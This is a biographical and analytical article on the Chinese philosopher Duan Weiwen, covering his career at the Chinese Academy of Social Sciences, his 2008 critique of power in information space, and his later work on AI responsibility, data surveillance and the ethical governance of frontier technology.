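# Duan Weiwen: career and work of a Chinese philosopher of science and technology

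## Education, research posts and professional roles

Duan Weiwen (段伟文) is a philosopher of science and technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), China's state research academy for the social sciences and humanities. His first degree was in physics. He published a book on the ethics of cyberspace in 2002 and later turned to big data and artificial intelligence. His career is of interest mainly because he was writing about the moral problems of the internet well before AI ethics became a subject of Chinese policy.

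There is little public documentation of Duan's education and career. The fullest account of his degrees and posts is *Weiwen Duan*, an undated profile in English and Chinese by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, written for his 2020–2021 fellowship there. The profile is a good guide to his positions at about that time, but it gives no starting date for any post, so it is a poor source for tracing his earlier career.

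### The academy and its Institute of Philosophy

CASS shares a history with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which now works mainly on the natural sciences, and the two are easy to confuse. In September 1949 the founders of the People's Republic provided for a single academy to oversee both natural and social science, according to 储's (2026) history of Chinese social science in those years, *新中国成立初期中国哲学社会科学的发展*. By 1956 the work had begun to divide. A new state commission for science planning dealt in practice with science and technology, while the Communist Party's propaganda department and the academy's department of philosophy and social sciences drew up the plans for everything else.

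The Institute of Philosophy, Duan's base for the best-documented part of his career, belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the 1950s and is now part of CASS. Its members do research, and some also edit journals and teach. According to the World Humanities Report's *ZHANG Zhiqiang*, the institute's director edits two philosophy journals and helps to run the philosophy department at the University of CASS, the academy's teaching university. The same report's *WANG Zheng* describes a colleague who edits another journal and a yearbook. Both specialise in Chinese philosophy, whereas Duan's part of the institute grew out of the Marxist philosophy of science.

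### How the discipline grew out of dialectics of nature

"Dialectics of nature" is the Marxist study of nature and science, named after an unfinished work by Friedrich Engels. The same Institute of Philosophy helped organise the field in China. Liu's (2026) *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China* begins its account in June 1956, when the institute set up a research group on the subject at the suggestion of the scholar Yu Guangyuan and others. Yu led the group, and a journal followed in October.

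Scholars in the field began writing about technology early, starting with its methods. In 1957 the journal published two short papers on the methods of technical work, one by Qian Xuesen, the founder of engineering cybernetics, and one by the philosopher Chen Changshu. Chen wanted philosophers to address the problems that engineers actually had, and thought they should know at least one science or technology well. At a national symposium in Harbin in 1960, scholars agreed to extend dialectics of nature beyond the philosophical problems of the basic sciences to engineering, agriculture and medicine.

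The present discipline, philosophy of science and technology (科学技术哲学), took shape in the 1980s and early 1990s. Liu dates philosophy of technology as an organised specialty, with its own society, to a conference in Chengdu in November 1985. In 1988 Huang Shunji and colleagues published a textbook under the new name that broke with the old dialectics-of-nature framework. In 1991 Renmin University's press published a second textbook, which divided the course into three parts: what science and technology are, how people come to know through them, and what value they have. That plan, which Liu says teachers still follow, leaves an obvious place for ethics.

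Duan's 2002 book on cyberspace looks early compared with the trends in Liu's history. Liu traces the field's changing interests through a series of monographs from Northeastern University in Shenyang, the centre of the best-known Chinese school of philosophy of technology. Half of the ten volumes in the first set, published from 2001 to 2003, are about technological innovation. None of the ten has ethics in its title, and the first volume in the series that does came out in 2005. In Liu's account, artificial intelligence becomes a leading theme only after 2015. The comparison is rough, since one university's series is a small sample. Liu also writes mostly about the northeast and does not mention Duan.

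### Education

Duan took a bachelor's degree in physics at Central China Normal University in Wuhan, then a master's degree and a doctorate in philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China in Beijing. The Berggruen Institute's profile lists no years, thesis titles or supervisors for these degrees. Its earliest date is 2001, for a book on technology and everyday life.

Duan's move from physics to philosophy is a smaller change than it may seem to a reader used to Western philosophy departments. Liu writes that the scholars who entered the field from 1956 combined Marxist philosophy with a background in engineering and technology, and in 1957 Chen in effect asked for more of them. With a physics degree and two further degrees in philosophy, Duan is close to what Chen had in mind, although the profile does not give Duan's reasons for changing subject.

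### Posts around 2020

At the time of the Berggruen fellowship, Duan headed the section for philosophy of science and technology at the Institute of Philosophy. He also directed CASS's research centre for science, technology and society (STS), the study of how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. Only the Chinese half of the profile lists him as a distinguished professor (特聘教授) at the University of CASS.

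The English and Chinese halves also give different titles. In English Duan is "Director and Professor" of a "Department"; in Chinese he is head of a 研究室, or research section, with the rank of 研究员, or research fellow. The difference is in translation, not standing, since research fellow is the top research grade at a Chinese academy, equivalent to a full professor at a university. In the later record, 研究员 appears in English as "Research Fellow", which could be mistaken for a demotion.

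Duan had also been a visiting scholar at the University of Oxford, the Colorado School of Mines and the University of Pittsburgh. The profile gives no dates or hosts for these visits, so they cannot be connected with particular books or ideas. From 2017 he was also chief researcher on a large national research project.

Outside CASS, Duan sat on the editorial boards of two international journals. The *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* covers the social and ethical effects of information technology, a subject Duan had worked on since the cyberspace book. The *Journal of Responsible Innovation* covers how researchers and companies can consider the social effects of new technology while developing it. Editorial board workloads vary widely, and the profile does not indicate how much work Duan did for either journal.

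Duan was also one of the deputy chairmen of a Chinese committee of big data experts (中国大数据专家委员会). This is the role in the profile least related to academic philosophy. The profile does not include which body oversaw the committee, what the committee did or when Duan joined, and the title alone is not evidence of influence on policy.

### The change of affiliation by 2026

By the summer of 2026 Duan's affiliation had changed. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists him among its expert advisers. Fudan University issued the report in June for a forum at the World AI Conference. It lists him as a research fellow at two CASS centres, the Cultural Development Promotion Center and the AI Research Promotion Center, and does not list the Institute of Philosophy among his affiliations. The Chinese edition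 of July, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), gives the same two centres, as 文化发展促进中心 and 人工智能研究促进中心, so the change is not a translation error.

The move took place between the 2020–2021 fellowship and June 2026, but the sources consulted give no more precise date and don't specify which of Duan's earlier posts ended. Yang and colleagues list Wang Qingjie, another adviser, as chair of a philosophy department in Macau, and Fu Changzhen as director of an institute of applied ethics in Shanghai. If Duan had still headed a section of the Institute of Philosophy or the STS centre, his entry would probably have mentioned it, so both headships had probably ended by then. It is less clear whether he still held the professorship at the University of CASS and his editorial board positions, since people often leave such titles out of a two-line note.

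The same entries list Fu as president of the Shanghai Society of Ethics and another adviser, Yan Hongxiu, as vice director of the science and technology ethics committee of the Chinese Ethical Society. None of the sources consulted, including Duan's entry and the Berggruen profile, mentions an office in a learned society for Duan, though he may have held one.

It is also unclear what the new centres do, as neither edition of the Fudan report describes them, but their names suggest some change of emphasis. Duan's earlier posts at CASS were in philosophy and STS, while one of the two new posts is in a centre for AI research. Duan's research interests have shifted in the same direction. Around 2020, the Berggruen Institute listed Duan's specialties as philosophy of science and philosophy of information technology, with a recent focus on big data and AI. The 2026 list includes philosophy of science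 and technology, the ethics of science and technology, and social and ethical studies of artificial intelligence.

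## Books and information ethics, 2001 to 2014

Duan published three books between 2001 and 2014. Guangdong Education Publishing House published *Truss up Time: Technology and Life World* (被捆绑的时间) in 2001, and Jiangsu People's Publishing House published *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* (网络空间的伦理反思) in 2002. *Acceptable Science: Reflection on the Foundation of Contemporary Science* (可接受的科学) followed in 2014 from Science and Technology Press of China. The Berggruen Institute lists the books without describing them, and none of the other sources consulted summarises their arguments, so their subjects can only be inferred from their titles.

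By 2000, Duan had co-written an article on the ethics of technology with Liu Dachun, a philosopher of science at Renmin University. Liu and Zhang Xingzhao list that article and the cyberspace book as references in *A Few Viewpoints on Internet Ethics*, an undated Renmin University paper.

The best source for Duan's arguments in these years is a 2008 chapter, *Reflections on Information Ethics beyond the Knowledge-Power Structure*, in a volume on applied ethics from the People's Publishing House. Duan argues that digital technology has created a new kind of space for people to live in, and that those with the most knowledge and resources dominate it, largely by influencing people's attention and desires. The chapter ends with an ethics intended to limit that dominance. The argument is compressed and relies heavily on European philosophy, especially Martin Heidegger's.

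### Three dimensions of information space

"Information space" is Duan's term for the space-like settings that information and communication technologies create, such as cyberspace. Duan describes three dimensions of it: the world as data objects, human attention, and being with others.

The idea of the world as data objects starts from an old picture of space as an empty container, as in geometry, whose contents an outside observer can measure and control. Heidegger thought modern technology leads people to see everything this way, as stock waiting for use. A river becomes a store of energy, and people become a resource too. Duan applies this to information. People extract information from whatever they can know about, turn it into symbols and numbers, and compute with it to control things in real time. In the process, knowledge becomes a flow of information separate from the people who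 created it, which others can produce, trade and use like any other resource.

Heidegger also held that people are, to begin with, already in the world and busy with things that matter to them, rather than observing it from outside, and that space gets its meaning from this activity. For him, nearness depends more on concern than on distance. Someone wearing glasses usually notices the picture on the far wall and not the glasses, so the picture is nearer in Heidegger's sense. Duan restates this in terms of attention, so that what is near gets a lot of it and what is far gets little. People create information space by looking for information that suits their interests and needs, and by putting out information for others to find. Duan uses "intentionality", the philosophical term for this directedness of the mind, more or less to mean attention.

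For the third dimension, Duan draws on the idea of "intersubjectivity" from Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, that many people share a world that exists and is valid for all of them. People online therefore share information space, but on unequal terms, because some have what Duan calls a "worldmaking power" to decide how the world appears as information and so reshape what others attend to and how they meet. Duan calls the result a "field", citing the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used the word for a social arena where people hold unequal positions.

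The point about unequal power does not require Heidegger. His account adds the claim that attention makes up the space rather than just happening inside it. If that is right, a company that steers people's attention also shapes the world they live in, which goes further than selling them a product. The rest of the chapter depends on this step.

### How power builds up

The "knowledge-power structure" in the title comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that knowledge and power reinforce each other and control people indirectly. Foucault's model was the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates cannot tell when a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. Duan thinks similar indirect control exists throughout information space, where everyone both takes part in the structure and is subject to it.

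Duan begins his analysis of power in information space with the parties that build it. They include users, access and content providers, public and non-profit information services, hardware and software makers, industry managers, government departments and the state. Those with more knowledge and power dominate the others, and two feedback loops strengthen their position.

Duan calls one of these loops the technology spiral. New information technology makes people want more and better versions of it, so development keeps speeding up. Each round strengthens the companies and other organizations that provide it.

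The market spiral starts from the fact that a network becomes more useful as more people join it. Duan cites Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value to each user grows in proportion to the number of other users, while its total value grows as the square of the number of users. If a network grows from 10 users to 20, each user can reach 19 others instead of 9, and the total value roughly quadruples. As the network grows, people outside it miss more, which gives them a reason to join.

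Duan rejects the idea that this favours ordinary users, even though they supply the value, because the market spiral works on top of the technology spiral. New users join a network that somebody else provides, and ordinary participants rarely become dominant. The chapter gives this point only a sentence, but the arithmetic supports it. A person who leaves the 20-user network loses all 19 connections, while the network loses only about a tenth of its value. In a network of a million users, one departure reduces the value by about two parts in a million. A single user therefore has almost no bargaining power, even though users as a group produce the value. Still, Metcalfe's law concerns only the total value and not who gets it, so Duan's conclusion rests on the technology spiral.

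Duan uses the spirals to explain why people join and stay, and the "manufacture of desire" to describe what happens to them once they are there. Information businesses, above all the online culture industry, compete for attention, and desire is the strongest form of attention they can work on. In Duan's view, they reduce feeling to desire, which leaves people short of genuine feeling, and then supply endless new desires as a substitute. A small group turns the attention of many people into wealth. Duan adds that people absorbed in this world are less likely to ask whether the structures of power around them are legitimate or fair. In the same chapter, Duan borrows the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's idea of "hyperreality" to describe simulations that seem more real than the things they simulate.

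Duan does not think the structure is complete. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had predicted that cyberspace would become independent of the ordinary world. Duan says this did not happen, but the internet still gave ordinary people new power in areas such as disclosing information, public comment, consumer rights and criticism of academic work. Duan calls this empowerment, meaning more freedom to choose and act and more control over the resources that affect one's life. The chapter takes four conditions for empowerment from the World Bank: access to information, inclusion and participation, accountability, and local capacity to organise.

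### Four harms

Duan explains the harms with two more philosophical terms. "Alienation" means separation from what a person essentially is or should be, and Duan admits that this is an idealist and essentialist notion. "Falling" is Heidegger's term for how people become alienated. In his account, freedom makes people anxious, so they give it up and live like everyone else, without choosing or taking responsibility. They pass the time in idle talk and curiosity, and can become addicted to satisfying their wishes. Duan claims that the knowledge-power structure tempts people into falling by exploiting their weaknesses.

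The most political of the four harms is the combination of the digital divide and information barriers. Duan treats the divide between the information-rich and the information-poor as a way society creates and maintains classes, not just a temporary shortage of computers. Information barriers are restrictions that a rigid power structure imposes on the online world. Where power is structured as a pyramid, so is the right to obtain and publish information, and a medium that could flatten the pyramid is bound to meet restrictions.

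Duan accepts that filtering and surveillance can help protect information security, but has three reservations about filtering and other barriers. They may block neutral information and new ways of creating knowledge. Filtering usually does not affect the "corrosive" consumption of information, because of the complicated interests involved. Consumers also end up paying for the filtering. Duan writes cautiously and does not name a country or system, but is objecting to how filtering works in practice.

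The question soon became a public one in China. In April 2009 four government departments required schools to install filtering software called Green Dam on their networked computers, mainly to keep minors away from pornography and similar material. According to *網絡知識份子公共話語的反思*, an essay in a Hong Kong journal, many internet users worried that filtering for schoolchildren would turn into control over what everyone could read. This resembled Duan's worry about neutral information, but Green Dam officially targeted the kind of material that Duan thought filters usually left alone.

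The second harm Duan describes is an online identity with no grounding. People present themselves through text, images and sound, and imagine how they look to others. Duan thinks what they imagine often comes from the shared fantasies of a group, such as a subculture, rather than from real contact with other people. They can try out several selves and lives, but they risk fragmenting the self and surrendering to the group's fantasy.

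The loss of a sense of reality and time is partly Baudrillard's idea. A high-definition image that copies reality no longer helps people imagine it, because the image has taken reality's place. Duan's remarks on time are more concrete. Someone absorbed in an online game loses the cues that normally mark the hours and goes by the game's calendar or by feeling. Time seems to pass more slowly than it does, and the player may forget about it altogether.

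That leads to compulsive use, which Duan calls information addiction. Duan compares it with drugs, which tempt people with hallucinations and act on the chemistry of the brain. Duan argues that online games and similar entertainment are designed to tempt and manipulate users' attention directly, and that users find this hard to resist. In this view, the cause lies in the product as well as in the player's character. But the chapter has no data on how many people have the problem or which features cause it, so the comparison with drugs remains an analogy.

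### Rights, communities and the self

Duan's remedy begins with information rights: the rights to access and publish information, to privacy, to intellectual property, to information security and to the preservation of cultural diversity. At a minimum, these are negative rights, meaning that others must not interfere with them. He describes them as the result of constraint and compromise among those who own, provide, use, manage and follow information. Next, he argues that people are responsible for what they do online, and that judging an action requires looking at its short- and long-term effects both in information space and outside it.

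Duan models "information-ecological justice" on environmental justice, the idea that people have a fair claim to the environment they depend on. Duan argues that information space has become an artificial environment in which people must have and use information to survive, so information rights should count as natural rights or basic human rights. Some of them, such as access, might even become positive rights, which oblige somebody to provide something and not merely to refrain from interfering.

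For online communities Duan proposes self-government with rules that stay open to revision, in five steps:

1. The members start with an initial consensus.
2. They turn it into the community's original rules.
3. A new and specific ethical conflict comes up.
4. The members consult and discuss it.
5. They adopt new rules.

A forum might start with a general agreement to be polite, for example, and then find that its rules do not cover publishing another member's private messages. The members would discuss the case and add a rule. Duan says the method works only if the community has ways to hold such discussions and offer ethical guidance.

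Duan makes self-ethics the foundation, however, because life online is fundamentally a person alone in front of a screen. Self-ethics means bringing one's online and offline selves together, and using reflection and self-management to deal with addiction, anxiety and loss of autonomy. Duan models it on Foucault's "technologies of the self", the practices by which people work on their own conduct. Its first principle, socialisation, is that one's fulfilment and happiness should not obstruct other people's legitimate fulfilment and happiness, in intention or effect. The second, retaining capacity, is that present enjoyment should not reduce one's future ability to develop or feel happiness. A player who enjoys a game all night and harms nobody else satisfies the first principle, but could break the second if the habit wears down the ability to study or enjoy anything else.

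The whole programme is a form of what the British sociologist Anthony Giddens called "life politics". Life politics is about how to live once people have choices and tradition no longer decides for them, whereas emancipatory politics tries to free people from oppression on a large scale. Duan uses life politics as a small-scale politics in which grassroots power limits hierarchical power and self-ethics counters the temptations each person faces.

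### Whether the remedy fits the diagnosis

Duan's solution does not match the problem he describes, because he blames a structure that providers dominate and that keeps getting stronger, but bases his solution on individual self-management. The mismatch is worst with compulsive use. If a game's design makes it hard for players to resist, it has already weakened their ability to reflect and manage themselves.

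Foucault gives Duan a reasonable defence. If power works through people's habits and desires, changing those habits is a way of resisting power, not a retreat from politics. But this covers only part of the diagnosis, because the spirals and the information barriers do not depend on any one person's habits. One disciplined user who leaves a network of a million barely affects its value, as the arithmetic above showed, and self-control does not open a blocked source of information.

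The case for the chapter as an answer to structural power therefore has to rest on rights and grassroots action. These are collective, and Duan's examples of consumer campaigns and public criticism are real forms of pressure. But they need people to be able to find and publish information, which the barriers restrict. The rights are also weak if they come out of compromise between unequal parties, because the compromise will probably favour the stronger ones. Treating them as natural rights avoids this, since a need for information does not depend on bargaining power, and a positive right to access would be a real structural change. But the likely providers of that access, governments and companies, are among the parties Duan wants to restrain, and Duan does not say who would make them provide it.

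The five-step procedure also assumes that a community's members control its rules. Sun Weiping, a colleague at the Institute of Philosophy, doubted this in *The Directly Challenging Internet Ethics* (2008), a chapter in the same volume. Sun observed that service providers, internet companies and powerful users often set online norms, which may well reflect their interests.

Other Chinese scholars were proposing more conventional remedies. Wu Yuan, Wang Ling and Chen Youqing (2007) surveyed research on internet morality in *网络道德研究现状与趋势* and reported proposals for codes of conduct, laws, technical monitoring and moral education. Liu Dachun and Zhang also wrote of a knowledge-power structure and of information rights, so neither idea was Duan's alone. But they went on to assign separate duties to technical experts, the public and government. Duan's account of how online businesses capture attention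 is more developed than theirs, but it assigns no specific duty to the games' designers.

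## The move to big data and AI ethics, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Duan took charge of a research project on the "intelligence revolution", due to run until 2022. It was a major project (重大项目) of the National Social Science Fund, China's main state fund for research in the social sciences and humanities. Major projects are among the fund's largest awards, and Duan led the team as its chief expert. The Chinese title in the Berggruen Institute's profile translates roughly as "a philosophical study of the intelligence revolution and the prospect of humanity's deep technologisation". The title suggests that the project was about what technology does to people, as well as how AI systems should behave. None of the sources consulted lists the project's results, so it is unclear which of Duan's later publications came out of it.

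The project started as AI ethics was becoming a concern of the Chinese state. In July 2017 the State Council issued a plan for developing a new generation of AI. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) describes it as the first official Chinese document to discuss AI ethics. *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (侯, 2022), a Japanese survey of Chinese research on the subject, counts about 15 uses of the word "ethics" in the plan, which treats ethical norms as a safeguard for developing the technology. By 2017, Duan had been writing about the ethics of digital technology for 15 years.

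### Responsibility for machines that only seem to act

In 2017, Duan published an article on values and ethics in the age of AI (人工智能时代的价值审度与伦理调适) in Renmin University's journal. According to 侯's short summary, Duan holds that AI can look like a subject, a being that acts on its own account, but has no will, self-awareness or free will. It only imitates what a subject does, because people designed it to. Duan therefore calls it a "pseudo-subject".

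Duan's basic model has three parties: a controller, an AI system together with its designer, and an ordinary user. It replaces the usual division between humans and AI, which he also rejects. If a bank buys a program to decide who gets a loan, the bank is the controller, the software company is the designer and the applicant is the user. A dispute over the decision is therefore between the applicant and two organisations, both of which know more about the program than the applicant does.

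The model implies that designers must practise "responsible innovation", which means considering their responsibility to society and humanity as well as to users. It also implies that when an artificial agent causes a problem, people should separate responsibility for controlling it from responsibility for designing it. For example, the company is mainly at fault if the loan program is unfair because the company trained it on poor data, but the bank is mainly at fault if it uses the program to screen job applicants, which the program was never meant to do.

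In the 2017 model, designers and controllers have duties of their own. This partly fills a gap in Duan's 2008 chapter, which left much of the remedy to users' self-management.

Wu Tongli (吴童立) would not accept this premise. 侯 also describes a 2020 article in which Wu argues that an AI system is truly autonomous if it can judge a situation independently and adjust its rules to reach a decision, and that people should recognise such a system as a moral subject. Duan's view has the practical advantage that a company cannot blame its own product. But the more a system adapts after its release, the harder it is to tell whether a failure came from its design or from how somebody used it. Duan could reply that releasing an unpredictable system is a choice that people can be held responsible for. This reply would keep responsibility with people, but it would not settle how the designer and the controller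 should share it.

### The 2020 book and the facial recognition fellowship

Shanghai People's Press published Duan's *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* (信息文明的伦理基础) in 2020. None of the sources consulted describes its contents.

Duan's 2020–2021 Berggruen fellowship was about the ethics of developing and using facial recognition. He planned to lead the drafting of a comprehensive report that would consider what China could learn from other societies' attitudes to the technology and draw on Chinese culture and philosophy.

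According to Lee and Zhou's *FRT Regulation in China*, the Chinese government uses facial recognition widely for public security and social control. State-owned companies record customers' faces when providing telecommunications, banking and transport services, and private companies use the technology for online payment and residential security. A report by a philosopher at a state academy might have had some influence in this area, but none of the sources consulted mentions a finished one, so it is unclear whether it ever appeared.

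### The gaze of data

The best record of Duan's thinking around this time is his talk at an AI ethics forum in Hangzhou, which the Berggruen Institute summarises in *Ethics in Digital Governance*. The institute dates the forum to 6 June but gives no year. It was probably 2021, since another speaker discussed Google's December 2020 dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

Duan's subject was "people under the gaze of data". Digital records turn behaviour into data, which makes people into something others can measure and know about. Only some people have the right to look at this data, and most people have little idea where it comes from or how others use it. Duan drew some of this from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Zuboff argues that companies such as Google make money by collecting data on users' behaviour to predict and influence what they do.

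Platforms can do this without understanding a user's mind. Duan compared their methods to the "as if" philosophy of Hans Vaihinger, a German philosopher who thought that people use ideas to find their way around the world, whether or not those ideas represent it accurately. In Duan's example, if more men than women watch Argentinian football matches, a data system will probably label anyone who watches them as male. The system can still use this label even though it is wrong for some people.

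Duan called data a new "skin", because people leave traces of it on whatever they touch. Unfavourable or suspicious traces become "data scars", which cannot be removed. He also worried about "possibility management", the use of past data to decide which opportunities people have now and in future. A missed payment at 20, for instance, might count against someone who wants to rent a flat at 30.

In 2008 Duan had used Foucault's panopticon as his model of power, but in the talk he said that society had moved on to what the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze called a "society of control". Deleuze thought that power no longer depends mainly on closed institutions such as prisons and schools, but on continuously tracking people and adjusting what they can do. Duan described this change as a move from hard to soft "biopolitics", Foucault's word for power over people's lives.

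This makes Duan's earlier remedy less useful. A user can try to resist a tempting game, but a woman whom a platform has labelled male may never find out, and cannot correct the label by managing herself better. Being careful about what one says does not help much either because, as Duan pointed out, much of the analysis uses metadata, such as the time, length and location of a phone call, not the conversation itself. He also thought platforms like Facebook were dangerous mainly because they might find ways to control public opinion and emotion in general, rather than because they influenced particular users.

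Duan explained the lack of protection with "culture lag", the American sociologist William Ogburn's idea that technology and other material culture can change faster than the laws, ethics and beliefs that regulate them. Duan wanted philosophers to ask how to reduce the harm done in the meantime. He mentioned a passenger who jumped out of a ride-hailing car because she did not trust the driver, and asked whether anyone could have prevented it.

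Duan proposed a new social contract to balance technological progress against risk. He gave the example of assisted and autonomous driving, which needs constant data about the road and the inside of the car, and which existing law was not equipped to handle. He also wanted people to use their anxiety about data to think about what sort of future they want. He thought technology could help government solve many problems more efficiently, but he warned against "machine bureaucracies" and the belief that technology alone can fix social problems.

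The weak point in Duan's call for this contract is its assumption that the future society will be one of data and AI surveillance. People are left to negotiate only the terms of surveillance, although for facial recognition the main question is often whether to have it at all. The contract also brings back the 2008 chapter's problem of compromise between unequal parties.

### Ethics becomes policy

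In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on strengthening the ethical governance of science and technology (科技伦理治理), meaning the rules, reviews and bodies that handle ethical risk in research and its uses. Branches of the national society for dialectics of nature, Duan's discipline, responded with forums on ethics education in March and May, a seminar on teaching the subject in July and another on major technological risks in September, according to an editor's note in *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* (2022). The note does not name the speakers, so it does not show whether Duan took part.

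Duan contributed to the World Internet Conference in November 2022. China Daily's *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference* (2022) includes a short statement in which he says that data and algorithms have caused new conflicts of values. He calls for dialogue between disciplines and cultures on the ethical basis of digital technology and AI, so that technology becomes a "responsible, trustworthy and passionate force for good". The statement is much more general than the Hangzhou talk and does not mention surveillance or unequal power. The caption still lists Duan as director of CASS's STS research centre, so his change of affiliation by 2026 probably came after November 2022, at least for that post.

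### Deep-seated risks in frontier science

Duan's most recent major statement in the sources consulted is *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (Duan, 2025), an article in the journal *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*. It is unclear whether a Chinese version came first. In the abstract, the only part available without a login, Duan argues that China is making progress in building institutions for ethical governance but needs to better understand the risks they are meant to handle. The article covers the life sciences as well as AI. One of its keywords, "deep technological application", may be a translation of the phrase for deep technologisation in the title of the 2017 project.

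The argument has three steps, starting with the claim that new technology transforms the sociotechnical system, which includes the technology and the people, institutions and rules through which it works. The ethical risks are therefore structural. Suppose, to use an example that is not Duan's, that hospitals start using AI to read scans. The obvious risk is that the program misreads one. But if it usually does well, hospitals may train fewer doctors to read scans, and insurers may start to treat the program's reading as the standard. After some years, few people would be able to notice its mistakes, even though no single hospital had done anything wrong. Testing the program would not reveal this problem.

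Other Chinese researchers have sorted the risks by type. In *前沿科技的伦理风险*, a survey from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) list seven: safety, life, privacy, the environment, morality, disasters and combinations of technologies. They also recognise that frontier technology can restructure society, so they differ from Duan partly in emphasis. Their list is easier for a reviewer to use than Duan's approach, which is better for finding harms that build up across many organisations. However, it is harder to say who should prevent those harms.

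The difference matters for the kind of ethics review China has been developing. *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (Xinmin Evening News, 2025) described measures that make universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for the ethics of their own AI work. Under these measures, those with the means should set up an ethics committee. Reviews focus on fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications. A hospital's committee could use these criteria to check a scan-reading program, but it could do little about a national shortage of doctors who can read scans.

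In the second step, Duan treats people's perception of risk and their ethical norms as shared, provisional assumptions that the relevant groups keep updating. This resembles his 2008 procedure for online communities, now applied to governing frontier science. The case for it is strong if culture lag is real, because fixed rules will be out of date by the time a technology is widely used.

The third step is that risk perception is systemic and malleable, and that it both shapes and enlarges the room for innovation. The abstract does not explain how. One way may be that a recognised risk gives researchers a problem to solve. At the Hangzhou forum, Cao Jianfeng of the Tencent Research Institute described methods that let organisations develop an algorithm together without sharing their data. Privacy concerns create demand for such methods, which then allow projects that those concerns would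 otherwise rule out.

However, if risk perception is malleable, a company or government can also try to enlarge the room for innovation in a less attractive way, by persuading people that a technology is safe without making it safer. Whether Duan's third step is good advice depends on which method is used, and therefore on who does the persuading and what evidence they have.

### Five measures

Duan proposes five measures to take in advance:

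1. Define ethical boundaries for scientific inquiry.
2. Set appropriate ethical and legal thresholds.
3. Develop open and comprehensive governance mechanisms.
4. Improve the public's literacy in the ethics of science and technology.
5. Uphold the principle of proportionality.

A boundary presumably marks research that nobody should do, while a threshold is a condition a project must meet before it goes ahead. Open governance needs public literacy, because people outside science and government can take part usefully only if they understand the issues.

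Proportionality, a familiar principle in law, usually requires that a measure serve a legitimate aim, that no milder measure would achieve it, and that the harm not outweigh the benefit. The following example is the writer's, not Duan's. A housing estate wants to scan residents' faces at the gate to keep strangers out. The aim is legitimate, but a key card would work nearly as well, and a resident can replace a stolen card but not a face. Compulsory scanning therefore fails the test, although the estate might still offer scanning to residents who prefer it. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses has a better case for scanning faces, because someone with a borrowed card could do far more damage there.

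The principle can also protect researchers, because a heavy restriction on a low-risk project would fail the same test. It is unclear from the abstract whether Duan is more concerned with excessive uses of technology or excessive regulation.

### Whether provisional norms can hold

If norms are only working assumptions, people who want to innovate faster can always ask for another revision. Revision is meant to improve norms, but under commercial or political pressure it may only weaken them.

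侯 cites a 2019 article presenting the views of Chen Xiaoping, who chaired the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Chen argued that new industries always have problems at first, that only further development can solve them, and that holding an industry back merely delays the solution. That may be true of some technical faults, but as a general rule it would justify loosening almost any norm that gets in the way. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, advises European policymakers to treat the Chinese government's rhetoric on AI ethics with great caution, and points to the government's use of AI for surveillance. This criticism is of the government, not Duan, but it shows why his proposal needs some protection against the interests of those who apply it.

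Duan's best protection is the first two measures. Ethical boundaries would rule out some research however promising it looked, and a legal threshold is harder to change than a voluntary code because changing it means changing the law. Duan is therefore not proposing that everything be open to renegotiation at any time.

But boundaries and thresholds are norms too, and if all norms are provisional, so are these. The two parts of the proposal fit together only if some norms are much harder to revise than others. For example, people who want to relax a boundary might have to produce evidence that the danger has fallen, while anyone could tighten it as a precaution. It also matters who the "relevant groups" are. If they are mainly developers and officials, the revisions will tend to favour innovation, whereas including patients, residents and others who bear the risks makes it more likely that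 the groups will catch what the developers missed. The abstract leaves both points open, so the objection still has considerable force.

### Adviser to the Fudan report on superintelligence

In 2026 Duan, by then at two other CASS centres, was one of nine expert advisers to Fudan University's report on the risks of artificial superintelligence. Neither the English nor the Chinese edition lists him on the 12-member writing team, which was led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng. The list of advisers does not describe what each did, though a footnote credits another adviser, the law professor Zhang Ping, with a point about legal liability.

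The report's theories therefore belong to Yang and colleagues, not Duan. Yang and colleagues discuss superintelligent systems as possible subjects with first-person experience, and propose ethical contracts between humans and machines. This differs from Duan's 2017 view that AI is a pseudo-subject, although he was writing about the AI of that time and may think differently about superintelligence. Duan had also called for a new contract in his Hangzhou talk, but that was a social contract about data and surveillance, and he did not propose machines as parties to it.
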